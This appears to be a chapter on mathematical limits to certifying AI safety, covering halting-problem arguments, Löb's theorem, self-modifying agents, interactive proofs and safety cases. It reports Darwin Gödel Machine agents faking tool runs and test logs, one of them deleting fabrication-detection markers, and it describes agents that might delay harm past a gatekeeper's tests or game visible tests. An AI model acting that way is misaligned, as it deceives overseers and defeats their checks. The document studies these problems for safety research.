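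The halting problem explains much of the first theorem. Suppose a theory of this kind could prove "P never halts" for every program P that never halts. A checker could then run any program P while searching for a proof that P never halts, and eventually either P would halt or the checker would find a proof. The proof would be correct, because if P did halt, the theory could also prove that it halts, and would be inconsistent. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there must be some program that runs forever without the theory being able to prove it.

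### A program that a system cannot vouch for

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time. They define the three terms as follows:

- *Accurate*: the system answers every question correctly or abstains.
- *Trusted*: a group of people trust the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may come from a proof, from tests or from both, and it may be mistaken.
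- *Human-level*: whenever a person can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The simplest version of the proof is about a system A that always gives a verdict on whether a program halts, or answers "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program G that does three things:

1. Run A on G's own code.
2. If A answers "halts", loop forever.
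3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answered "halts", G would loop and A would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives that answer about G. But then G reaches the third step and stops, so "halts" is the right answer, and A cannot give it.

People who trust A can conclude that G halts by assuming that A is accurate and following the argument in the last paragraph. They then have a short proof of something that A can never report, so A is not human-level.

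This version assumes that A always finishes and never answers at random. To drop both assumptions, Panigrahy and Sharan give G two inputs, a program P and a record T of A's work on P. G checks whether T is a genuine record that ends with A vouching that P halts on every input. If so, G runs P on (P, T) and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise, G stops. When A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only after A has correctly vouched for it. Suppose that A could vouch for G, and let T be the record of its doing so. Given (G, T), G would have to return something different from its own output, which is impossible. So the probability that A vouches for G is zero.

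The same method works for other properties, including whether a program ever does something harmful, as long as A always finishes and does nothing harmful while checking.

### Does a system have to match people every time?

The theorem depends heavily on requiring a system to match people on every problem they can prove. A system could solve every other problem that mathematicians and programmers have ever solved and still not count as human-level because of G. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

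Developers can't remove the exception by teaching A the right answer about G, because that would create a new system, A′, and the same recipe would produce a new program, G′, that runs A′. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that such programs may turn up in practice, since general-purpose systems might well call themselves.

But failing on G shows little about ability, because people fail similar tests. Suppose Maria never makes a false statement, and someone asks her, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so she stays silent. Friends who trust her can correctly predict that she won't answer "no", but she can't give that prediction as her own answer without making it false. By the theorem's standard, Maria reasons less well than her friends, though each of them would fail on a similar question about themselves.

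A may have all the information its users have. It can prove that G halts if A is accurate, but it can't answer "halts" unconditionally, because G would then loop. A second system that relied on A's accuracy could conclude that G halts.

The users' proof is also only as strong as their trust in A. If they trust A because it has answered a million questions correctly, they have strong evidence that A is accurate and therefore that G halts, but they don't have a proof in the ordinary sense.

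The theorem stands, but changing "every problem" to "nearly every problem" removes the conflict. The theorem does not rule out a system that never vouches wrongly, that people have good grounds to trust, and that solves far more problems than people can.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove another version for systems that may sometimes be wrong. Here A can answer at random, and the frequency with which it answers "halts" about a program serves as its confidence. If A ever gives that answer about a program, the program's real chance of halting must be within 25 percentage points of A's confidence. This time the program runs A on its own code many times to estimate how often A answers "halts". If the answer comes up more than half the time, the program loops, and if less, it stops. The results are as follows:

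| How often A answers "halts" | Program's chance of halting | Chance that calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | At most 1% | More than 25% |
| Exactly half the time | At most 10% | 25% to 75% |
| Less than half the time, but sometimes | At least 99% | Less than 75% |
| Never | At least 99% | No requirement |

A can only meet the standard by never answering "halts", although the program almost always does halt.

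This definition is much stricter than ordinary calibration because it applies to each program separately. The theorem doesn't rule out a forecaster who is well calibrated over a thousand claims but is wrong about a program designed to prove her wrong. Logical inductors can likewise handle sentences about their own prices.

### One success or no failures

Testing has a limit that doesn't involve self-reference. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, compare the claim that a proof exists with the claim that no failure exists. Let R(a, w) be a check that a program can always finish. The two kinds of claim have these forms:

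- Σ₁: ∃w R(a, w), meaning that some w passes the check.
- Π₁: ∀w ¬R(a, w), meaning that no w passes it.

For a mathematical statement a, let w be a candidate proof and let R check whether w proves a. One successful candidate shows that a is provable. For a computer program a, let w be an input together with a number of steps, and let R check whether the program fails on that input within that many steps. One failure shows that the program is unsafe. A million runs without a failure do not rule out a failure on the next run, unless the tester knows that they cover every case.

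*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that testing cannot show to be safe. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, and the program passed every test of up to a million steps. Pérez-Acle also tested a program that opens the safe if it finds a square of at least one million. It failed at step 1,001, so a 1,000-step test would have missed the failure.

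The distinction explains why checking one answer is easier than certifying a system. One proof is enough to show that an answer is provable, but the claim that a system will never give a wrong answer covers every future question. The 106 million tests of lean-zip could have revealed a fault in its verified code, but they couldn't show that there was none.

Kang and Kim prove that training a language model on every known fault doesn't get around these limits. Suppose a guesser proposes candidates, a checker tests each one, and the search answers "no" if it finds no example within a limit that can depend on the question. A "yes" is always right, because the checker has confirmed an example. But if the type of question is undecidable, the search will wrongly answer "no" to infinitely many questions. If there were only finitely many wrong answers, a table could correct them, and the search and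 table together would answer every question correctly, which is impossible for an undecidable type.

The proof assumes only that the guesser is a program that always produces another guess, so it covers every future language model as well as today's. A better guesser is still useful, because it finds more faults within the same limit, and infinitely many mistakes can still be a tiny fraction of all cases. But however good the guesser is, a failed search doesn't guarantee that there was nothing to find. This matters more in safety testing than in mathematics, where a failed search for a proof wastes some time, because a failed search for a fault may persuade someone to use a dangerous program.

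A guesser can still help to establish that a particular program is safe by looking for a proof of safety instead of a failure. Such proofs usually rely on an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start, remains true after every step and rules out a failure. In the heating example, staying within 4 degrees of the target was an invariant, and a few lines of algebra proved that it held for infinitely many minutes. Kang and Kim accept this and recommend building systems so that a proof of safety exists before anyone uses them. Their theorem is compatible with that advice because it concerns what tests can establish.

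Some requirements are even harder to check because a finite record can neither confirm nor refute them. One example is a requirement that a program eventually answer every request, with no deadline. An unanswered request may still get an answer, and the next request may never get one. Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing requirements that a program can visibly meet, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. Once the program has published the statement, nothing it does later can undo that evidence.

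### Two theorems about AGI

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to use Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide whether an arbitrary agent is an AGI. In Majumdar's definition, an agent is an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way to score performance, and limits on time, memory and other resources. Majumdar applies the theorem because whether an agent meets this definition depends only on its behaviour, and some agents meet it while others don't.

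Rice's theorem doesn't apply here because it covers all programs, including those that run forever, whereas Majumdar considers only agents that stay within the resource limits. Suppose the tasks are a thousand puzzles and each agent has an hour for each. A checker could run any agent on every puzzle and work out its score within a thousand hours. If an agent made random choices, the checker could go through all the possibilities, which would take much longer but would still end. The question is therefore decidable in this example, even though the example seems to satisfy Majumdar's assumptions.

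Majumdar's theorem in its general form therefore doesn't hold for real machines, because they are finite. If there are infinitely many tasks, and the machine's limits grow with the size of the task, some questions become undecidable again, such as whether an agent succeeds at every task, but this requires a separate proof. Majumdar's definition is still useful, because anyone who uses it to call a system an AGI must say which tasks they mean.

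*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) covers finite machines as well as systems that accept unlimited inputs. Its first part argues that, for systems that do not change, no method of certifying safety can at once be infallible, recognize every safe system, and run fast enough to be practical. If the system accepts unlimited inputs, the obstacles are Rice's and Gödel's theorems. For finite machines, the paper uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. A structure could describe a computer and its surroundings, so a checker that could certify safety across all possible finite computers would contradict the theorem.

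But a hospital that wants to run an AI system on one computer doesn't need a guarantee for every possible computer. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a checker can decide whether any one finite system is safe by going through all its states. He wants the wider guarantee because a system that modifies itself might turn into any of the others. That reason doesn't apply to a system that stays fixed, so undecidability isn't an obstacle there.

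Even when a check is possible in principle, it can take too much computation to carry out. A perfect method of playing chess exists in principle, but the game has about 10⁴⁴ positions, far too many to examine one by one. Gumbau Mezquita shows that some safety requirements are also extremely hard to check on a fixed machine, but acknowledges that the result concerns the worst cases. A particular hospital's requirement may be much easier to check.

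In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a stated requirement. They propose instead to build models from operations that already have proofs, and to require the models to halt. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this gives only local guarantees, but the buyer of a fixed system is asking only for a local guarantee.

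### When the program is not arbitrary

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligent system. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. For example, anyone can predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Likewise, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

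Turing's theorem, Rice's theorem and Gödel's first theorem rule out a single method that works for every program or every statement, but they don't show that a particular AI system lacks a proof of safety. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) therefore overreaches when it counts these limits as a reason to think alignment unsolvable, although it grants that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

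*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, but accepts that they can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program. The paper also quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone could think of, so one counterexample would refute it. Nobody has produced a counterexample for a general system, but the theorems don't rule one out.

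Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the point about particular programs by assuming that a superintelligent system might run arbitrary programs as part of its work. CSER answered that engineers could design the system not to. That answer is less reassuring now that AI agents routinely write and run code, because a proof about an agent doesn't automatically cover each program it writes.

A gatekeeper can check those programs one at a time and doesn't have to reach a verdict on all of them. Pérez-Acle divides programs into those a gatekeeper must admit, those it must refuse, and the rest. The gatekeeper can do its job if there is a checkable list that contains everything in the first group and nothing in the second. Operating systems already use eBPF verifiers this way, to admit only add-on programs that the verifiers can prove safe. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires each program's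 author to supply a proof. Checking the proof always finishes, even though searching for one might not.

A gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program will also exclude some safe ones. Someone can write a program that looks for its own approval by the gatekeeper and takes a forbidden action only if it finds that approval. A reliable gatekeeper will never approve this program, so the program never does anything forbidden. The gatekeeper therefore always excludes a safe program that is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own code.

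Programs like that seem to be rare unless someone sets out to write them. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. In 98.2 per cent of cases, methods that could abstain determined whether a program would ever take a forbidden action, and they were never wrong. They did worse at determining whether a program's output could reveal a secret, settling 42.6 per cent of the cases with a known answer.

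Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million longer programs made of random instructions, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs of the greatest length, but a 128-step test missed none at any length. These results show that undecidability need not cause trouble often. They don't give an error rate for code written by an AI agent, because that code isn't random, and an agent that wanted to deceive the gatekeeper might write it to delay the harmful action until after any test.

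Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem holds even with abstention, because their definition of accuracy already allows it. Abstaining does answer Gumbau Mezquita's argument about fixed systems, but it means no longer recognizing every safe system.

Turing's and Rice's theorems don't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is limited. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so a checker could in principle follow it until it stopped or repeated a state. But there can be far too many states to follow in practice. A memory of 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, allows some 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

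A time limit has a similar drawback. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what programs do in their first T steps must sometimes spend nearly that long itself. In a simulation, eight checkers each faced a program that ran the checker on the program's own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. At every limit tested, from 8 to 1,024 steps, the checker that ran the program for the whole time was right and the other seven were wrong.

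Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem also has a time-limited version. For any limit T, there is a program that will not halt within T steps. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, but A itself must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. For finite machines, most of these impossibilities therefore become tasks that may take far too long.

The most useful reply is to demand a proof before accepting a system, because a proof that relies on an invariant can avoid the long search. Gödel's second theorem still applies, since every safety proof has to assume that some formal theory is consistent. But Kang and Kim point out that every proof in the theory shares this one assumption, and that mathematicians have studied it for a century. Without a proof, people have to make a new and much less familiar assumption about each new program.

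Proving that a system behaves correctly is easiest when engineers designed it with a proof in mind, as they did with the seL4 kernel. Nobody arranged the billions of numbers in a language model to make its behaviour easy to reason about. A proof also needs a precise requirement, and nobody has yet written one for "this system gives sound medical advice".

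## Does a verdict survive when the system learns or rewrites itself?

A verdict on an AI system applies to the version that someone examined, in the setting they had in mind. Suppose a hospital tests a system that recommends drug doses and finds that it makes very few mistakes. Any of these later changes could make the result misleading:

| What changes | Example | What the hospital can no longer rely on |
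|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The developer trains the model to give shorter answers | Its measured error rate and calibration |
| Memory | The system stores a note that a patient has no allergies, and the patient later develops one | Advice based on the note |
| Tools | The drug database switches from daily doses to single doses | Calculations that use the database |
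| Rules of inference | A programmer adds a shortcut for combining the risks of two drugs | The proof that all the rules are sound |
| Setting | Doctors start using the system for children | Tests on adult cases |

Some of the evidence for a verdict may still hold after the system changes. A soundness proof covers each rule separately, so a programmer who adds one rule usually has to prove only that rule sound. Nobody can check weights one at a time, because further training may adjust billions of them and affect unrelated behaviour. In the experiments with planted hints, for instance, a later stage of training made one family of models disclose their use of the hints less often.

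The hospital can repeat its tests after each update. That gets harder if the system rewrites itself, especially if it does so often or becomes more capable than the people testing it.

### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

A system that designs a smarter successor can't check it by predicting everything it will do, because a system that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. In *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the Vingean principle. Similarly, a programmer who loses to her own chess program can't predict its moves, but she may have good general reasons to expect it to win. Fallenstein and Soares use formal proof as a model of such general reasoning, although they doubt that real systems would act on proofs alone.

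A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is a problem for this model. Let T be a formal theory of the kind that Gödel's theorems cover. Löb showed that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. So T can prove "whatever T proves is true" for a particular statement only if it already proves that statement.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P":

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P", because that is equivalent to L.
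2. T also proves "T proves L", because checking a proof is a calculation that T can reproduce. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of P in T.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only reasoning available in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
4. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". With step 3, this gives "if T proves L, then P", which is equivalent to L.
5. So T does prove L, and by steps 1 and 2 it proves P.

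Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which P is "0 = 1".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for self-modifying AI in 2013. Suppose system A takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. A designs a faster system B that follows the same rule, and tries to approve B with this argument:

1. B takes an action only if T proves the action safe.
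2. If T proves an action safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore every action B takes will be safe.

A can prove the first line by examining B's code. But by Löb's theorem, T proves the second line for a given action only if T already proves that action safe. If T proved the second line for every action, it would prove every action safe, including giving a patient ten times the right dose. So even though B uses the same theory that A relies on for its own actions, A would have to prove each of B's actions safe in advance, which defeats the purpose of building B.

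A can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarizes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result in this way: an agent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory proves strictly fewer statements than its own. (Consistency is enough if "safe" means that no failure ever occurs. If a failure did occur, the theory could prove that too, and would contradict itself.)

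Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard theory of the whole numbers. Let PA₁ be PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA₂ be PA₁ plus the axiom that PA₁ is consistent, and so on. An agent that started with PA₁₀ could approve a successor that used PA₉, which could approve one that used PA₈. After ten rewrites the agent would be using PA, and the next successor would have to use a weaker theory.

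### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found ways to limit the loss. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that they constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. An agent may still lose any power above that level. The paper itself proposes adding an "assertible" predicate to a theory, which lets the theory verify its own soundness in a special sense. An agent using this approach would have to accept "it is assertible that this is safe" as a good enough reason to act.

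The same paper considers letting B search for proofs but not act. A would check each proof and take the action itself, so it would not need a general guarantee about B, just as a proof kernel can check a language model's proofs without a guarantee about the model. But A would have to keep checking every proof, and B would never become an independent successor.

Another approach is to assume more. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented the principle "if P is provable, then P" in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light. They assumed that a large cardinal exists, meaning a set so big that standard set theory cannot prove it exists. As in Harrison's proof about HOL Light, the extra assumption makes it possible to build a model of the logic inside the logic. But the principle covers only proofs that do not use the extra assumption. Approving a successor that also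 used that assumption would require a theory with a still stronger assumption.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains that three common assumptions about belief lead to Löb's theorem once sentences can refer to themselves: an agent that believes P and "if P then Q" also believes Q, an agent that believes P believes that it believes P, and an agent believes every theorem of its logic. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief then become inconsistent. The paper offers two logics that avoid this. Any such logic has to weaken at least one of the assumptions or restrict self-reference.

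An agent can also give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would keep their properties over time. This is closer to how people trust each other, but small risks add up. With an independent 0.1 per cent risk of a dangerous mistake at each rewrite, a system would have only about an even chance of getting through 700 rewrites without one.

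### Can a theory prove its own consistency after all?

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that people have drawn too strong a conclusion from Gödel's second theorem. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) treats consistency as a series of claims, one for each derivation D, that D does not prove a contradiction. Gödel's formula combines these claims into one statement about all numbers. That statement is stronger than the series because Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot rule out interpretations with extra, "non-standard" numbers that do not correspond to any real derivation.

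Artemov proves the claims in the series one at a time:

1. Take any derivation D in PA. It contains finitely many formulas, so their complexity has a limit.
2. PA can define truth for formulas up to that limit, although it can't define truth for all formulas at once.
3. By that definition, the axioms in D are true and each step preserves truth. Every line of D is therefore true, and since "0 = 1" is false, it cannot be one of them.

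A program called a *selector* writes the appropriate proof for any D, and PA proves that the selector always works. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepts Gödel's theorem but concludes that formal systems face no logical barrier to verifying their actual derivations. He thinks this also removes a supposed barrier to self-verifying AI.

The result doesn't let A approve B in advance. A can prove that, for every derivation D, PA proves D free of contradiction. To conclude that every D is free of contradiction, A would have to assume that what PA proves is true, and Löb's theorem rules out that assumption. A can examine a particular proof once B has produced it, but A doesn't need the result to do that.

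Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, declines to judge Artemov's philosophical claim but shows that a theory T can prove another theory W consistent by this method if and only if T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent." This condition is trivial when W is T itself. But T can't use the method to prove the consistency of a successor's theory that adds the axiom that T is consistent.

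Artemov recognises the danger of a trivial proof and describes a trick selector that first checks whether D proves a contradiction. If D does, the selector uses that contradiction to "prove" that D is harmless. PA also proves that this selector always works, but this gives no reason to believe that PA is consistent. Artemov excludes such tricks by requiring a sound informal argument behind the selector, and he notes that logicians also need informal judgement to decide whether Gödel's formula expresses consistency. This reply is fair, but it means that a sceptic's confidence has to come from the informal argument about truth, since the formal proof shows only that the argument needs nothing beyond PA.

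### Gödel machines, old and new

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a self-improving program. It starts with axioms about its own code, its hardware, its surroundings and its goal. While it works, it searches for a proof that a rewrite of its code would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. It makes the rewrite only if it finds one.

Proofs of this kind are very hard to find for useful changes to real programs, and they depend on assumptions about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that a proof-based agent must start with arbitrary probabilities for different environments, so its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. For example, to prove that a new dosing program would help more patients, a Gödel machine would need axioms about how patients respond to drugs, and those axioms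 could be wrong.

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with tests. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that works on its own code, in a cycle like this:

1. The program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. That agent proposes a change to its own code and makes it.
3. The program tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive, and later versions can build on it.

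The agent's language model stays fixed, and the agent changes only the code around it, such as its editing tools. The search keeps many versions, so it can continue from an agent that looked unpromising at first. In the May 2025 experiments, the best agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

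Some agents also cheated on the tests by claiming to have run tools they had not run and producing fake logs of passing tests. The researchers then asked the system to reduce these fabrications. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect fabrications. Requiring proof would not have solved the problem, because a Gödel machine with the same badly chosen goal could have proved that removing the markers would raise its score.

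*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several related systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent together with its descendants, because the agent that programs best may not be the best starting point for further improvement. Gödel Agent rewrites its own code while running. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a software problem, so a test that finished before the task began applies to an earlier version of the agent.

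Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, uses proof for a more modest purpose. Her system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and it can change its own rules for running them. Each change must come with a Lean proof that it adds to what the interpreter can do without altering the results of existing programs. Lean's kernel checks the proof, so it doesn't matter who or what proposes the change.

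One change in Amin's demonstration lets a number act as a multiplication instruction. The expression (2 3 4), which had no meaning before, now gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker accepts this change but rejects one that would double every numerical result, since (+ 1 2) would then give 6. The system can also change the test for accepting changes, but only if that change passes another test one level up.

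This avoids the successor problem because the checker examines each change as it comes, so nobody has to prove in advance that all future changes will be acceptable. It also shows that preserving a precise property is much easier than proving an improvement. The interpreter's rule doesn't test whether a change is useful, and it would preserve an old mistake just as it would a correct result.

### A weak checker and a strong prover

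If each new system is more capable than the one before, the older one needs a way to check claims it could not have worked out itself. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes interactive proofs, in which a weak checker asks a stronger prover random questions.

In Carlson's simplest example, the checker is a woman who can't tell red from green, and the prover is a man who claims that her two wallets are different colours. She shows him the wallets, puts them behind her back, and swaps them or leaves them alone at random. Then she asks him which is which. If the colours differ, he can always answer correctly. If the wallets look identical, he has to guess, and has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Each further round halves a liar's chance of passing them all:

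| Rounds | Chance that a liar passes every round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | About 1 in a million |
| 30 | About 1 in a billion |
| 100 | About 1 in 10³⁰ |

To bring the chance that a liar passes down to ε or less, she needs log₂(1/ε) rounds, rounded up. She still can't see the colours, and the man's intelligence doesn't help him as long as he can't predict or observe her swaps. The chance that a liar passes is different from the chance that a claim which has passed is false, as Carlson warns about similar tests for prime numbers.

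Interactive proofs can settle much harder questions than the colour of a wallet. Carlson describes one in which the checker asks the prover to count the solutions to a large logic problem, then asks about a series of simpler problems derived from it. A prover who lied about the first count must keep lying to stay consistent until the checker reaches a problem small enough to solve herself.

Carlson wants people to check the first general system this way, that system to check the second, and so on. The risk would grow slowly. If each check had a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system, the chance of even one such error in a million generations would be less than 1 in 10²⁴.

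The difficulty is stating "this system is safe" in a form that such a proof can handle. Carlson says this requires a precise property, a proof method that suits it, a mathematical representation that connects the two, and suitable random numbers. For the representation, Carlson gives each axiom and rule in a robot's control system its own prime number, and represents a behaviour as the product of the primes involved. In one example, the prime 31 stands for the test "Is task ethical?" and the path to that test is 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. Anyone can confirm that the robot's path includes the test by checking that 558 is divisible by 31. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the test gives the right answer, and Carlson acknowledges that people cannot yet, in general, describe ethical axioms precisely.

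Carlson also suggests testing randomly chosen behaviours. But the wallet test works because every round has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a liar, whereas a random test of behaviour has no guaranteed chance of exposing an unsafe system. If a system gives dangerous advice in one case out of a million, a million random tests have about a 37 per cent chance of missing the fault. Getting that chance below 0.1 per cent takes about seven million tests, compared with ten rounds of the wallet test.

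The method suits some narrower questions better. Carlson describes a quick random test of whether two control programs of a restricted kind always behave the same way. A hospital could use such a test to check whether a rewritten module still behaves like the approved one, without defining safety.

### Certifying the system again after each change

Gumbau Mezquita, whose result about fixed systems appeared earlier, also asks whether anyone can know in advance that a safe system will stay safe after a rewrite. He models rewriting as a rule that turns each program into its next version. He proves that for many such rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the rewrite changes its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

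That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. In his example, the property is giving an output for every input, and the rewrite makes a program respond only to the input 0. Every program that had the property loses it, so a checker given such a program can always correctly return "no". The question is undecidable for other rewrites, such as one that might turn a safe program into one that does harm exactly when some other program halts.

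A system can also keep changing without losing a property that someone has proved. Suppose a program outputs 2 today, 4 tomorrow, and 2 more each day after that. Its output never settles, but it is easy to prove that it will never be negative. Amin's interpreter is a more useful example. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the permitted changes can stop his theorem from applying, though this also limits self-improvement. He also accepts that the theorem does not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

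The practical answer is to stop the system after every change and certify the new version before it resumes. If the system keeps running during the check, it acts for a time without a valid certificate. Suppose it rewrites itself after every hour of work and each check takes six hours. It would work only one hour in seven if it waited for the checks, and if it didn't wait, each version would be replaced before its certificate arrived. Checking several changes together would reduce the time spent on checks, as would rechecking only the parts that a change could affect.

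Repeating tests gives weaker evidence than repeating a proof. Gumbau Mezquita describes a system whose testers add one question at each stage. Each version answers all the current test questions correctly and every other question wrongly, so the testers record a perfect score every time. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but a system that could see the tests and was rewarded for passing them might come close. Testers can make this much harder by choosing new questions at random and keeping them secret.

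Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first. He thinks the supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervised, and would then need a supervisor of its own. But a proof kernel can check proofs from provers far more capable than itself, and it doesn't have to change when the provers do. The supervisor needs general intelligence only where nobody can state a requirement precisely enough to prove that the system meets it.

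People usually manage without a formal account of how to get things right the first time. They try something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Some AI safety researchers therefore think such an account matters mainly for self-improving systems. Developers can repair an ordinary program after it fails, but a flawed self-improving system may design its own replacement, approve it using the same flawed reasoning, and become too powerful to correct.

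Careful review without proof may not be enough in that case, because reviewers can share a blind spot. Suppose they believe that each of 50 changes has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being safe, which gives about a 95 per cent chance that all 50 are safe. If five of the changes involve a danger the reviewers haven't thought of, and each of those five is really only 90 per cent likely to be safe, the chance that all 50 are safe falls to about 56 per cent.

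Critics answer that a bad change is much more likely to make a system worse at its job than dangerous, so developers can usually test a change afterwards and reverse it. That is probably true of ordinary bugs, but it is less reassuring when a change raises the score, as removing the markers did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers could discard that version because it ran in an isolated environment and they still had the earlier ones. A hospital could also restore an earlier version of its dosing system, but patients would already have received doses from the faulty one.

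## What evidence would justify calling a general system well-founded?

Evidence about whether to trust a system usually comes in several kinds, such as test results, proofs about a few components, experts' opinions and records of past use. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects this evidence to a stated claim, and is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (Rushby, 2013) describes two purposes for an assurance case. It should reason to a standard close to mathematical proof, even if the evidence is less certain than an axiom, and it should let other people follow and challenge the reasoning. A useful case also lists the doubts that remain.

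Suppose a hospital wants to use a general system for one job. The system will read each adult patient's notes and warn a pharmacist if a new prescription conflicts with an allergy mentioned there. Doctors write the notes in ordinary prose ("came out in hives after penicillin as a boy"), so a simple search would miss many allergies. The hospital claims that the pharmacist will get a warning in all but 1 in 10,000 of these conflicts. A short case might look like this:

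| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital has defined "conflict" correctly | Three allergy specialists approved the list of related drugs | Rare reactions that the list leaves out |
| Version 4 of the system recognizes conflicts | It missed none of 30,000 test conflicts | Testers may have overlooked some misses |
| Future notes will resemble the test notes | Testers drew the notes at random from last year's records | New drugs, or a new style of note |
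| Every warning reaches the pharmacist | 1,000 staged warnings all arrived | The network may fail under heavy load |
| The hospital runs only version 4 | Staff compare the installed files with the tested ones | The supplier may alter an outside service that the system uses |

### Doubts about reasoning and doubts about premises

Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, argues that every concern about a safety case is one of two kinds of doubt. *Logic doubt* is about whether the main claim follows from the supporting claims. *Epistemic doubt* is about what people know, including whether the supporting claims are true and whether the authors have forgotten something.

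Computers can remove most doubt about an argument's logic. Rushby proposes writing the argument's structure in a formal language so that a program can check whether the conclusions follow from the premises. Where a step has no formal proof, the author can use a rule that amounts to "because an expert says so" and attach the expert's reasons as a comment. An evaluator can then delete an assumption and see which steps no longer follow. If the evaluator deletes the claim that the hospital runs only version 4, for example, the argument no longer shows that the test results apply to the installed system.

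Rushby (2017) adds that evidence and supporting claims combine differently. People weigh several pieces of evidence for one claim together, so a survey of published cases could make up for some disagreement among the allergy specialists. But the main claim needs every supporting claim to hold, so an excellent list of drugs can't make up for a broken network.

Epistemic doubt is harder to reduce. Rushby used a proof assistant to verify a version of the ontological argument, a medieval argument for the existence of God. The formal proof is correct, but he expects most readers to respond by examining its premises and the meaning of its conclusion more closely.

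Experience in aviation also suggests that premises deserve most of the attention. Rushby reported in 2013 that every software-related incident in commercial aircraft began with faulty requirements for the wider system, or with a mismatch between those requirements and the ones given to the programmers. Part of the reason is that aviation engineers check their code unusually thoroughly, so a company that checked its code less carefully would probably have more ordinary programming errors.

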